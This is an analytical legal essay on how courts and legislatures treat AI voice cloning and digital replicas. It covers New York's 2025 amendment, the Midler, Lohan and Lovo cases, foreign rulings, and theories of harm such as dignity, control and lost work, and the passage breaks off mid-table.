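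Greenberg also doubted that judges apply neutral laws neutrally. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying for it, yet courts held each liable on different legal grounds, partly because the systems worked differently inside. Judges could easily differ over voices in the same way, even when applying a clause that doesn't mention technology. A judge who considers only what listeners hear may conclude that Sky was Johansson's voice, while one who considers how OpenAI says it made Sky will conclude that the voice belonged to another actress.

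Greenberg thought that neutrality favours established businesses, since it makes newcomers obey rules designed around older products. He proposed that Congress list the technologies that copyright covers and let an agency decide whether each new one is equivalent to something on the list. If a technology had no equivalent, its makers would usually pay a fee set by the agency, and copyright owners could not block them.

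Linford accepts most of this diagnosis but not the proposed solution. Every item on a list of technologies has unclear boundaries, so a court may have to compare a new tool with several categories instead of interpreting one broad phrase. Copyright owners might also have to wait for the agency before they knew whether they had any rights. He also disagrees that neutrality is a pretence, because Congress deliberately chose to treat new tools like old ones. He most likes the proposal's compulsory fee, which he thinks courts could sometimes order instead of banning a useful technology. A fee makes sense for a song whose owner mainly wants to be paid, but it would be a poor remedy for someone who, like Johansson, has refused to lend her voice at any price.

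On balance, Linford's argument is stronger for voices. "Computer-generated" is unclear when an impressionist records a line and an engineer uses software to bring it closer to the star's voice. The phrase also separates imitations that affect the victim identically. Bette Midler would have had the same complaint against Ford whether it had used a backing singer or a program. It is still reasonable to argue for singling out software because a human impressionist can do only a few voices and a few hours' work a day, while anyone with a laptop can now produce thousands of recordings. But a drafter worried about scale could write the law to address it directly.

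Craig's *Technological Neutrality* offers a qualified defence of neutrality that allows for such changes. She argues that real neutrality means adjusting rights as circumstances and values change, not merely stretching them over each new technology. The idea is attractive, but it gives up much of the promise that a neutral law can be left alone. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, had already pointed out that people use "neutrality" in several senses. For instance, a ban on "voices made from recordings of the person" names no tool, but in practice would catch cloning software and almost no human mimics.

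### How New York redefined a digital replica

On 11 December 2025, New York changed its definition of a digital replica of a dead performer. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025), shows the deleted words beside the new ones.

| | Definition from 2020 | Definition from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | So realistic that a reasonable observer would believe that this performer, and nobody else, was performing | "Highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as the performer's voice or visual likeness |
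| Where it appears | A new, original sound recording or audiovisual work | A sound recording, image, transmission or audiovisual work, with or without sound |
| Real performances that someone has altered | Not mentioned | Included, if the change materially alters the performance's fundamental character |
| Recordings of other sounds that imitate the voice | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned |
| How it is made | By computer | By computer |

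The test is now whether an observer would recognise the person, rather than what the observer would believe. If a concert featured a computer-made image of a singer who died in 1995 performing a song from 2024, the promoter could have argued under the old wording that no reasonable observer would believe the dead woman was performing. That argument fails under the new wording, because people can recognise her while knowing that she is dead. A photorealistic still picture of her now counts as a replica too. A cartoon probably doesn't, since it isn't highly realistic, and neither does an unaided human impersonator, since the performance isn't computer-generated.

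New York replaced one open standard with another. The old definition relied on a reasonable observer, which was vague but established whose opinion counted. The new test, "readily identifiable", doesn't specify who must be able to identify the person. It could be the general public, a singer's fans or her sister, and a judge will have to choose.

The amendment also changed when using a replica is unlawful. Under the 2020 law, an estate could sue only over a replica used as a fictional character in a scripted work or in a live musical performance, and only if the use was likely to deceive the public into thinking the estate had authorised it. A clear disclaimer in the credits was a complete defence. The legislature removed the deception test and the disclaimer defence, extended the law to audiovisual works and sound recordings generally, and made the use unlawful only if the user knew the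 replica was unauthorised. DWT's *New York State of Mind* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a producer may still use a replica to portray a dead star as herself in a docudrama, but now needs her heirs' consent to cast her in a fictional role.

Sheffner describes the 2020 provision as closer to consumer fraud law than to intellectual property law, and the Roadmap notes that it gave film-makers and artists more freedom. The legislature then removed a few phrases about deception, which turned a law that protected audiences from being misled into one that lets estates control performances.

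The law firm MSK calls the old definition "much narrower", which is true of the replicas it covered but not of the people. The 2020 law defined a deceased performer as a deceased "natural person" who had regularly performed for a living. The amendment replaces "natural person" with "personality", which here, as in California's act, means someone whose identity had commercial value. Read literally, this removes protection from a working actor whose identity had no commercial value. The amendment does not explain this change, which is easy to miss because it is outside the definition of a replica.

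### A general clause with listed examples

Drafters can also combine the two forms by writing a general clause followed by a list of examples. New York's law protects the owners of "any medium used for advertising" and then lists examples, such as newspapers and billboards, after the words "including, but not limited to". In 2025 the legislature added streaming services to the list. They were very likely covered already, but naming them removes the need to argue the point.

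The examples also help a judge interpret the general words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", which Linford uses to show that it can be unclear what neutral laws cover. A pram is arguably a vehicle. If the sign read "no cars, motorcycles or other vehicles", a judge would probably infer that it meant motor vehicles and allow the pram.

A voice-cloning clause of this kind might read: "No one may use a realistic imitation of a person's voice to cause that person or anyone else serious harm, for example by obtaining money, inventing an endorsement or fabricating evidence." Suppose the clause costs 400 units to draft, and nine cases in ten fall under one of the examples and cost 1 unit to decide, while the rest cost 20. The average case then costs 2.9 units. Leaving errors aside, the clause is cheaper in total than the pure standard from the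 18th case onward, and cheaper than the pure rule through the 315th. This advantage depends on choosing examples that resemble the common cases. If a legislature took all its examples from disputes over film stars, most cases would match none of them and cost 20 units each to decide.

### Vague words in a law about speech

Kaplow's method would count a speaker's uncertainty as one more economic cost, like a factory owner's uncertainty about pollution law. But a factory owner's excess caution leaves the river a little cleaner than it needs to be, while a satirist who is too cautious drops a lawful joke that her audience never knows it missed. This is partly why American courts demand more clarity from laws that restrict speech. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on making "indecent" material available to minors online, partly because speakers couldn't tell what it covered.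 Overbreadth, where a law clearly forbids too much, is a separate fault, though vague laws often have it too.

Winning in court may not make up for the uncertainty. New York's privacy law forbids using a person's name "for the purposes of trade", and courts have disagreed about whether that can include a film. Sheffner cites a convicted murderer who sued over a television film about his case. A judge barred the broadcast and a higher court overturned that order, but the channel needed eight years to defeat the claim. Sheffner's employer represents film studios, which want exemptions as wide and clear as possible, but an independent film-maker would have had much more trouble paying lawyers for eight years.

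He is especially critical of Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act exempts various kinds of expression, but only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. A documentary maker whose film fits a listed exemption therefore still has to work out whether the Constitution protects it, even though the list should have made that unnecessary.

New York's 2025 amendment has a similar problem. The old law exempted biographical works "regardless of the degree of fictionalization", and the new one exempts them "including some degree of fictionalization". A screenwriter who invents a conversation between a dead singer and her manager is presumably still exempt, but one who invents a love affair can't be sure. DWT finds the same problem in another New York law enacted that day, which requires advertisers to disclose AI-made performers who don't resemble any real person. The law exempts trailers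 if their use of such a performer is "consistent" with the film's, but it doesn't define "consistent". DWT expects that courts may need years to settle such points.

Precise exemptions can miss new forms of expression, which is why the Copyright Office preferred a flexible test. The exemptions should therefore combine definite examples, which a cautious broadcaster can rely on without further analysis, with a general clause for anything similar. The prohibition, by contrast, should be as precise as the legislature can make it, so that people can tell what it forbids. Some harmful imitations will fall outside a law written this way, as the majority in Vanna White's case feared, but the legislature can add those to the prohibition as they appear.

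## How courts apply old words to AI imitation

A person whose voice has been cloned has to sue under existing law, much of which relies on general words such as "voice", "portrait" or "identity" that predate AI. A judge then has to decide whether those words cover AI imitation, and which parts of the reasoning in earlier celebrity cases depended on the claimant's fame.

### Bette Midler's backing singer

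In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made a series of Ford commercials using popular songs of the 1970s, and tried to hire the original singers. Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he learned it was for a commercial. The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It had Hedwig listen to Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends thought the voice in the commercial was Midler's. The agency had a licence for the song, so Midler could only complain about the imitation of her voice.

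The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief", but found no law against imitating a voice. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In the court's opinion, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Noonan (1988) rejected several possible grounds before finding one that worked. Nancy Sinatra had lost a suit over a tyre commercial that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'", because she was in effect claiming rights in a song that the advertiser had paid to use. The comic actor Bert Lahr had done better against a company whose cartoon duck imitated his voice, but the court in his case relied on the damage to his market. Midler didn't make commercials, so she wasn't competing with Ford. California had a statute against using a person's "voice" without consent, but Noonan held that it didn't apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

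The case that helped Midler concerned a cigarette commercial that showed the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher at the wheel of his car, with his features hidden and the car's number changed. Some viewers still recognized the car as his from its markings, and the court held that California's judge-made law protected the attributes of his identity. Noonan reasoned that a voice is more personal than a car's decoration, so a singer should have at least as much protection as the driver. Judges often draw a principle from an earlier case this way. They decide which facts mattered (here, that people could identify the person), drop the ones that didn't (the car), and ask whether the earlier court's reason applies at least as strongly to the new dispute.

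Noonan limited the ruling to cases where a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice is deliberately imitated to sell a product. He added that not every imitation of a voice in an advertisement would be unlawful. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that company officials conceded at the trial that Hedwig had been told to imitate her, which made deliberate imitation easy to prove. Johansson would have found it much harder to prove in the case of Sky, because no similar instruction from OpenAI has become public.

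Noonan's reasons are broader than the ruling. He argued that a voice is part of someone's identity because we recognise a friend on the phone after a few words, which is as true of a schoolteacher as of a singer. Fame mattered more to his other argument, that Midler's voice was worth what the market would have paid her to sing. A later judge could therefore accept that everyone has an interest in their own voice and consider fame only when deciding how much money to award.

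The Ninth Circuit moved a little in this direction in 1992, when the makers of Doritos appealed against a verdict for the singer Tom Waits. They had broadcast a radio commercial that imitated his raspy voice, and a jury had awarded him $2.6 million in damages and legal fees, according to Judge Boochever's opinion for the court. The companies argued that Waits wasn't famous enough. The court replied that a singer needn't be a superstar and that damages could reflect how famous he was, but it still required the voice to be widely known.

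### A portrait in a video game

A company used a photograph of Abigail Roberson, a girl who was not famous, on about 25,000 advertisements for flour. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected her claim because it found no right of privacy in the state's judge-made law. The legislature responded the next year by creating one by statute. This law against unauthorised use in advertising or trade has never required the person to be famous.

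In 2018 the same court had to apply the statute's word "portrait" to *Grand Theft Auto V*. The actress Lindsay Lohan complained about a character called Lacey Jonas, who hides from photographers and describes herself as "really famous", and about two pictures of a blonde woman that also appeared in advertising for the game. In *Lohan v Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc*, Fahey (2018) acknowledged that digital technology did not exist when the legislature chose the word. But he applied a rule of interpretation that general words in a statute cover later inventions, citing an 1892 decision about a telephone company. Courts had long ago extended "portrait" and "picture" to drawings, and even to a cartoon, so including an avatar was a small further step.

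Lohan still lost, because the court thought the game showed a generic young woman rather than her. On the same day, the New York Court of Appeals (2018) rejected a claim by Karen Gravano, a reality television performer, over another character in the game, also because she wasn't recognisable. The court read the old word broadly enough to cover computer graphics, so advertisers couldn't escape the law by switching to them. But it kept a strict requirement that the person be recognisable, so game designers could still make fun of a type of celebrity.

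The test of recognition came from *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts*, a 1984 decision that helps an unknown claimant more than *Midler* does. An advertisement for a cellulite treatment showed a woman and her small daughter bathing, photographed from behind. Neither face was visible, but the woman's husband recognised them, and the court allowed a jury to decide whether they were identifiable. The court considered how many identifying features the picture showed and how clear they were, not how many people knew the woman.

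Lohan had also claimed that the character used her voice. The game's makers swore that it didn't, and she replied only that the character had her "voice resemblance and accent". Fahey rejected the claim in a footnote. Like Noonan, he read "voice" to mean the claimant's own voice, not one that sounds like it.

### Two voice actors and Lovo

In October 2019 an anonymous customer on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services, paid the actor Linnea Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. In May 2020 another customer paid the actor Paul Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for academic research. According to the actors, both customers worked for Lovo, a company that sold AI-generated voice-overs. In 2023 Lehrman and Sage heard a podcast partly narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They found that Lovo was selling its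 subscribers clones of both actors' voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

The actors sued in New York in May 2024, three days after OpenAI demonstrated Sky. Lovo asked Judge Oetken to dismiss every claim before hearing any evidence, so he had to assume that the actors' account was true. He was deciding which laws could help people in their position, not whether Lovo had broken those laws. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) let the contract claims continue because the Fiverr messages contained promises about how Lovo would use the recordings. The fraud claims failed, partly because they repeated the contract claims. A contract protects only the people who made it, so Lehrman would have needed some other law if Lovo had taken his voice from a podcast.

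#### Trademark

The actors argued that Lovo had misled the public into thinking they were associated with its product, which the federal Lanham Act can forbid. Oetken accepted in their favour that a voice can in principle work like a trademark, and that the claimant needn't be a celebrity, provided that buyers are likely to be confused.

The claim failed because the actors' voices were mainly their product, not their brand. A trademark identifies who made a product, but clients paid Lehrman and Sage for the sound of their voices. Oetken said more fame wouldn't have helped, and gave the example of the baseball player Babe Ruth, whose daughters had sued over photographs of him in a calendar. Everyone recognised Ruth, but the photographs were part of the calendar's content and didn't identify its maker.

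Judge Oetken then tested the actors' argument on a hypothetical newcomer to the industry who happens to sound very similar to Lehrman or Sage. He saw little reason why, under their theory, they couldn't sue her. She couldn't defend herself by showing that she hadn't known about them or meant to imitate them, because this part of the Lanham Act requires neither knowledge nor intention. Pointing out small differences between the voices wouldn't be enough either, because similarity is only one of eight factors that courts consider when they assess confusion.

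A company, rather than another actor, could own the rights to the voice the newcomer was accused of copying, because people can sell unregistered trademark rights, including rights in a name or likeness. Oetken gave the example of the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, who transferred his rights to a society before he died. The society successfully sued one of his granddaughters for using his name and likeness in her own business. Oetken concluded that if every performer could sue a double, trademark law would contain "a cause of action for, in effect, plagiarism". He distinguished cases in which an advertiser had used a lookalike of the director Woody Allen, because that advertiser was exploiting Allen's identity, whereas the newcomer would only be doing her job.

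Oetken's example closely matches the position of the anonymous Sky actress, if OpenAI's account is right. It also resembles Google's account of its NotebookLM voice. The radio presenter David Greene sued Google over that voice in 2026, and Google says it belongs to a paid actor. But Oetken's example assumes that the resemblance is accidental rather than the result of auditions held to find a double.

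In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet welcomes the judge's attempt to stop trademark law from expanding without limit. But the judge's distinction between brands and products still favours famous performers in practice, because they can more easily claim a false endorsement.

Some celebrities are trying to strengthen their position by registering trademarks. Matthew McConaughey has obtained US registrations for short clips of himself, including one of his line "Alright, alright, alright" from the film *Dazed and Confused*. Taylor Swift's company applied in 2026 to register recordings of her introducing herself. Oetken's discussion of Elvis Presley suggests that such registrations may cover little. Presley's estate had failed to establish a trademark in his likeness generally, but a court accepted that one picture of him, in a jumpsuit and holding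 a microphone, probably worked as a mark because he had used it to promote his shows. By the same reasoning, McConaughey's registration may help against an advertiser who copies his famous line, but much less against one who uses a clone of his voice to say something else. An unknown voice actor is unlikely to have a famous line to register.

#### Copyright

Both actors owned copyright in their recordings, and Sage's claim over one recording succeeded at this stage. Lovo had played investors part of her actual recording next to the clone to show how similar they were. Tushnet thinks Lovo might eventually have defended this as fair use, since a company can hardly show that similarity without playing the original.

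The claims over the clones themselves failed because the law lets people imitate a recording, and Kyle Snow's sentences were new recordings of words Lehrman had never spoken. Oetken saw no reason to treat AI differently from a human impressionist here. He did not decide what would happen if a clone reproduced an existing recording exactly.

The actors also objected to Lovo's use of their recordings to train its system. This claim is different because it concerns what Lovo did with the originals, and training may well involve copying them. Oetken dismissed it only because the actors never explained in their complaint what training was, and he allowed them to try again. Even a successful training claim would belong to whoever owned the copyright in the recording. For example, a broadcaster might own the copyright in every interview from which someone could clone a politician's voice.

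#### New York's word "voice"

The privacy law that began with Abigail Roberson gave the actors their best claim. Lovo argued that the word "voice" in that law didn't cover digital replicas. Because the legislature had expressly dealt with replicas of the dead in 2020, Lovo said, it must have meant to leave out replicas of the living.

Oetken replied that *Lohan* had already applied the law to computer images of living people before the legislature acted, so the legislature had no need to mention them. The *Lohan* court's reasoning about "portrait" applied equally to "voice", which was, if anything, the broader word because it didn't suggest a particular medium. He also relied on the law's purpose, which New York's courts had described as protecting a person's identity. If the law excluded clones, companies could freely take people's voices, and a clone made from a short recording can keep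 saying new things indefinitely.

The clones' continuing output also helped the actors meet the deadline for suing. This law gives people only one year from when the offending material first appears, and Lovo had published some of it much earlier. Oetken thought that the new recordings might restart the one-year period. This is a generous reading of a law written for photographs in newspapers, but a sensible one, because otherwise a company could clone someone's voice, wait a year and then use it indefinitely.

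Lovo also pointed out that it had sold the voices under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. New York courts regularly reject claims over fictional characters who have invented names but share some of a real person's traits. Oetken held that this didn't help Lovo, because it had allegedly taken the actors' whole voices and not just a trait such as pitch. Colleagues of the actors had said they recognised the clones, and Lovo had advertised its clones as practically indistinguishable from the originals. If an invented name were a defence, any company could avoid liability by renaming the clone.

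This reasoning works for people who aren't famous, but it may depend on how the defendant made the voice. Oetken describes *Lohan* as dealing only with visual images, and doesn't discuss the footnote that rejected Lohan's voice claim. The two decisions are consistent if "voice" covers a clone made from someone's recordings but not another person who sounds similar. On that reading, the newcomer in his example is safe under New York's privacy law, Johansson would have had trouble suing under it over Sky, and Midler would have no claim in New York over Hedwig's performance.

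Tushnet also thinks New York's law essentially covers advertising, so it may not forbid selling the clone itself, and advertisements for a lawful product may be lawful too. Oetken's opinion is unclear on this point. He emphasised Lovo's tutorials and promotional articles, but also noted that Lehrman's voice was allegedly the software's default. If Tushnet is right, the actors could have recovered little for their main loss, which was that clients could get their voices without hiring them.

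New York's consumer protection law gave the actors a partial answer. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices. Oetken reasoned that if subscribers needed the actors' consent, Lovo had sold them something worth less than it claimed, and the actors could sue as competitors who had lost customers to a misleading offer. A private citizen who did not sell voice work could not have made this argument.

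#### After the ruling

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued in October that their account of training was still speculative. Lovo then filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, a procedure for closing a business and selling its assets. The judge paused the case on 28 May 2026, before the hearing on the motion scheduled for 16 June. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) put the company's estimated assets at $245,224.

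The July 2025 opinion is an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts needn't follow it. No jury has decided whether Kyle Snow is Lehrman's voice. The actors had also hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission. Lovo's remaining assets would give each person little if divided among a large group.

### Recognition by whom

Chinese law covers imitation more directly. Articles 1019 and 1023 of the Civil Code forbid people to make, use or publish someone's portrait without consent, with some exceptions, and give voices the same protection as far as it fits. The articles protect people whether or not they are famous, and unlike New York's law, they aren't limited to advertising and trade.

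The Beijing Internet Court applied existing law to an AI voice on 23 April 2024, in a case summarised by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A voice artist called Yin had made a recording for one company, which passed it to another. The second company turned it into software that could read any text in his voice, and a third bought the software and included it in its own product. The court asked whether the general public or the public in a relevant field would associate the synthetic voice with Yin from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. It ordered the first two companies to pay him 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The third had to apologise but owed no damages, because it had paid a reasonable price and hadn't known that the voice was unauthorised.

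For an unknown professional, the most valuable words in this ruling are "relevant field", because the people who hire voice actors may recognise someone the public has never heard of. In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court listed the decision among its "typical cases", which signals to lower courts that they should decide similar disputes the same way, according to the National Law Review.

In December 2024, a court in Chengdu reached the opposite result in a case very like Oetken's example. It rejected a voice actor's complaint about an AI voice called Meng Shuai, according to *China new ruling on non-infringement of personality rights by AI voice*, an analysis by the law firm Marks & Clerk. The actor had regular clients but no public reputation. His reports put the similarity between the voices at 88% to 95%, while the app owner's put it at about 65%. The owner also said it had trained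 the system on open or licensed recordings, not the actor's. The judges listened to the voices, declined to rely on the reports, and found that the general public wouldn't connect the AI voice with the actor. They added that he had to tolerate a reasonable degree of similarity.

Marks & Clerk rightly criticises the court for demanding recognition by the general public, which would leave most voice actors without protection. But the actor might have deserved to lose anyway. If the company really hadn't used his recordings or tried to imitate him, Meng Shuai sounded like him by accident. The court's greater mistake was not making the company disclose its training data, so nobody found out whether it had done either. In Yin's case the use of the recordings was admitted, and in Lovo's the company had confirmed it in a letter. An ordinary claimant who can only judge by listening will often be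 unable to prove how someone made a voice unless a court orders the maker to explain.

### Berlin and the Indian High Courts

German courts protected voices from imitation well before AI. In 1989 a Hamburg court stopped an advertiser from imitating the late comedian Heinz Erhardt. On 20 August 2025 a regional court in Berlin extended similar protection to a well-known dubbing actor, after a YouTuber used a similar-sounding AI voice in two videos. The court treated the voice as part of the general right of personality, and saw no important difference between a human imitator and a machine. It ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000, based on what a licence would have cost.

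Everyone in Germany has this right, so the basic reasoning also applies to a claimant who isn't famous. But the way the money is calculated works badly for such a claimant. A famous dubbing actor can show what advertisers pay for his voice, while a licence for an ordinary person's voice might cost almost nothing.

Indian judges have based this protection on fame. In a 2023 order, the Delhi High Court protected the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and a catchphrase. In 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh, and held that companies violate a celebrity's rights by offering tools that convert recordings into that person's voice without permission. Similar orders followed in 2025 for the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan and the singer Asha Bhosle, among others. Many are interim orders, which judges grant quickly, sometimes before hearing the other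 side. They often bind unidentified people as well as the named defendants.

This speed is useful when a fake video is spreading, but each order protects one person. The judges typically begin with the claimant's career and reputation, then ask whether people can identify the celebrity. An Indian who is not famous would do better to rely on the Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* decision, which recognised privacy as a fundamental right of everyone, though that case concerned the state, not imitation by companies.

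Suppose a dental practice clones its receptionist's voice from recorded calls and keeps using the clone on its telephone line after she resigns. The *Midler* ruling wouldn't help her, and the Indian celebrity orders would help little, because her voice isn't widely known. In New York she could argue that the practice was using her own voice for trade. In Beijing she could argue that what mattered was whether her patients and colleagues recognized the voice. If the practice had instead hired someone who happened to sound like her, she would probably, and rightly, lose in New York. In either place, damages based on the market price of her voice might not cover a few hours of a lawyer's time. She would mainly want a court order making the practice switch the clone off.

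## Which harm the law is meant to prevent

Whether the dental receptionist should be able to make the practice stop using her cloned voice depends on what was wrong with cloning it. The practice may have misled its patients, avoided paying someone, or used her voice when she was entitled to refuse. A legislature has to decide which of these it wants to prevent before it can say what she should have to prove, or whether telling callers that they are listening to a machine would be enough.

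American law has mostly left this question open. Post and Rothman (2020) argue in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* that the right of publicity bans the use of someone's identity but doesn't specify the harm behind the ban. Abigail Roberson, the girl in the flour advertisements, said that they had humiliated her and made her ill. Post and Rothman point out that it is hard to tell whether the public was outraged by printing her picture at all, using it to sell flour, hanging it in saloons, or doing this to a teenager. New York's ban on such uses in advertising and trade was the right response if the problem was using her picture to sell flour, but it was too narrow if the problem was printing a girl's face without asking her.

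### Six harms

Post and Rothman divide the right of publicity into four interests: a person's performances, the commercial value of their identity, control over that identity, and dignity. AI imitation can also deceive an audience or replace paid work. Both harms overlap with damage to commercial value, but either can occur without it. Real disputes usually involve several harms at once, so it helps to invent cases that involve only one.

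The **performance interest** belongs to someone who has deliberately created a performance, such as a song or a dance routine. She must prove that the defendant used it, or made a new performance out of recordings of it, without her consent. She needn't be famous, and the defendant needn't have made any money. Post and Rothman imagine a studio making a sequel to *Top Gun* without Tom Cruise. Digitally reworking his old footage into a new performance may violate this interest, but hiring an actor to imitate him doesn't.

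A person's interest in her performances does not cover ordinary life, even when someone records it. A company that clones an actor's voice from her audition tapes might therefore violate that interest, while a fraudster who clones a private citizen's voice from her voicemail greeting would not.

Suppose a student film-maker copies the movements in an amateur dancer's online video onto a cartoon bear. He acknowledges the copying in the credits, nobody could recognise the dancer, and he would never have hired anyone, so the only harm is that he took her performance.

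**Commercial value.** This is what other people would pay to use someone's identity. Post and Rothman refuse to treat it as property in general, because biographers and gossip magazines also profit from famous people. They limit it to three kinds of unfairness:

- An advertiser may mislead customers about an endorsement. This can happen to people who aren't famous, and Instagram users sued Groupon for allegedly using their photographs to promote its deals.
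- A business may cheapen an identity that is already valuable. The talk-show host Johnny Carson won a case against a company that sold "Here's Johnny" portable toilets.
- An advertiser may avoid paying the usual price. Facebook users made this complaint when the company used their identities in advertisements aimed at their friends.

The claimant has to prove one of the three harms. The clearest case of a lost licence fee without the other harms involves a dead film star. Suppose a perfume company puts a tasteful AI portrait of her in an advertisement, with a notice that her family did not approve it. Her heirs lose a licence fee, but she no longer has a career to damage or a life to direct, and the notice keeps customers from being misled.

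**Control.** A law that protects a person's control over her identity covers every use she hasn't allowed. She has to prove only that the use happened and that she hadn't agreed to it. If a man uses AI to make a clip of his neighbour politely reading the weather forecast and posts it online, labelled as AI, she has a claim because she didn't agree to be in it, even though he earns nothing, fools nobody and doesn't make her look ridiculous.

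The idea of requiring consent to publish a person's likeness is older than AI. After portable cameras spread in the late nineteenth century, a New York bill of 1897 would have made it a crime to print anyone's portrait without written consent, and California passed a similar ban in 1899. Read literally, such a rule would let a governor stop a newspaper from printing an unflattering photograph.

**Dignity.** People have an interest in not being degraded. Post and Rothman would make the claimant prove that a reasonable person would find the use highly offensive, as American courts already do in false light cases. Tom Waits's complaint against the makers of Doritos was partly about dignity. He had a strict policy against singing in advertisements, and felt humiliated by a commercial in which he seemed to be singing.

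Someone can suffer an indignity even after giving up control. Suppose an actress is well paid to sign a release that lets a studio use her replica however it likes. The studio then puts the replica, clearly labelled, into a scene of sexual humiliation that she would never have agreed to perform. The release would settle the case if the law protected only control. Protecting dignity as well would give a judge a reason to set the release aside, though he might still enforce it.

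**Deception** harms the audience, even though the person imitated may be happy with the imitation. The claimant, who could be a customer or a regulator, has to prove that the imitation was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. Suppose a singer licenses her cloned voice to a company that sells "personal" birthday messages, and her fans believe that she records each one. They have paid for a personal recording that they didn't get.

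**Paid work.** AI voices can also take work from performers. To show this harm, performers would have to prove that a client would otherwise have hired them. Suppose an audiobook publisher dismisses its narrators and switches to a synthetic voice built, with permission, from the recordings of thousands of speakers. The voice resembles nobody in particular, and every book carries a notice that it is synthetic. The narrators have lost their income, but no law on imitation will help them because the publisher has imitated no one. They would need a union agreement or employment law. Lehrman and Sage faced both imitation and lost work, and Judge Oetken had to separate their identities from the service they sold.

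There is some evidence that people report this last harm. For *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,067 reports about voice cloning from people in the United States, including voice actors, along with 569 recorded incidents and 2,221 Reddit discussions. One of the six broad categories of risk they identified is "Individual Rights, Labor & Commercial Integrity". They also suggest that little-known voice actors may face greater risks than stars like Johansson, because attackers prefer targets with weak legal protection. A drafter can use the study to learn what kinds of complaint exist, but it doesn't measure how common each kind is among the public.

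The receptionist has few of these complaints. Her recorded phone calls weren't a performance, and her voice has little market value. The clone's messages are polite. She resigned, so she can't easily argue that it took her job. If the practice tells callers that the voice is synthetic, her best remaining argument is that it used her voice without asking her.

### The case for authority over one's own image

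*Deepfakes at Face Value*, by an Oxford philosopher, contains an argument that would support her. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image and voice, and that making a deepfake without permission violates this interest even if it does no harm. His reasoning has roughly six steps:

1. It is possible to wrong someone without harming her. A trespasser who walks through her house, damages nothing and leaves no trace has still wronged her.
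2. Such acts violate what the philosopher David Owens calls an authority interest, which is an interest in having the power to permit or forbid things. People value this power for its own sake, and not only because it protects them from harm.
3. Someone who makes a deepfake in complete secrecy can wrong the person in it, although she never suffers from it.
4. People act in public through their faces and voices. Each person therefore has an interest in being the only author of the performances that others attribute to her.
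5. A deepfake system takes a person's biometric data as raw material and generates a performance she never gave. Kirkpatrick calls this "algorithmic conscription".
6. Making a deepfake without permission is therefore wrong in itself, and any damage to the person's reputation or feelings is a further wrong.

Much depends on the third step, which Kirkpatrick supports with a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man uses a woman's public photographs to make a pornographic deepfake that nobody else can ever see or find out about. It can't damage her reputation or her feelings, but Kirkpatrick thinks the man has still wronged her. Öhman attributes the wrong to such videos being part of a wider system that oppresses women. Kirkpatrick replies that a rich, straight, white man depicted this way would have the same complaint. Other philosophers appeal to people's control over how others see them,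 but here nobody's view of her has changed except, perhaps, the maker's.

Kirkpatrick adds a case in which the content is accurate. A deepfaker re-enacts an adult film actor's scene frame by frame with a body double, then puts the actor's face on the double. The actor did perform the original scene, and anyone can watch it. Kirkpatrick compares the deepfaker to a creditor who forges a cheque for exactly the amount he is owed, even though only the debtor has the authority to sign it.

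Kirkpatrick admits that some readers won't think a secret deepfake is wrong, and that the disagreement may end in a stalemate. Most people seem to agree with him. For *Violation of My Body* (2024), Brigham and colleagues surveyed 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making such deepfakes without their consent, and opposed sharing them even more strongly.

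A more serious objection is that the argument rules out too much. If people have authority over every use of their image, it seems wrong to show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, paint a celebrity from a picture or draw a rude cartoon of a politician. Kirkpatrick answers that people may stop others from simulating them but not from depicting them. On this view, a painter or cartoonist uses skill to interpret the subject, whereas a deepfake system processes the subject's data to simulate that person's presence.

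This answer protects the cartoonist, but it makes the wrong depend on the tool. A skilled animator could build a photorealistic face by hand, and the person depicted might object as strongly as they would to a deepfake. Ula Hedwig used her own skill to imitate Bette Midler, so on this view she was only depicting her. And if OpenAI's account of Sky is right, nobody processed Johansson's voice, even if many listeners thought they heard her. That last result will appeal to anyone who wants to protect the Sky actress. But a legislature that accepted the argument as it stands would have to abandon technology-neutral wording, and judges would need to know how each replica was made to decide whether it wronged anyone.

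Post and Rothman accept that American law might give people control over their identities in advertising and on merchandise. But they argue that in public debate and the arts, the Constitution prevents the government from letting people decide how others use public information about them, except for narrow reasons such as serious confusion over whether the person took part. They wrote in 2020, before voice cloning became cheap, and a court might now decide that a convincing fake recording is more than information about someone. If Post and Rothman are right, though, the case for control is weakest for a film or political video whose maker openly says it is fake.

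### What a label can cure

A clear "made with AI" notice is a good way to tell these theories apart, because it removes some harms but not others.

| Harm | What a clear notice changes |
|---|---|
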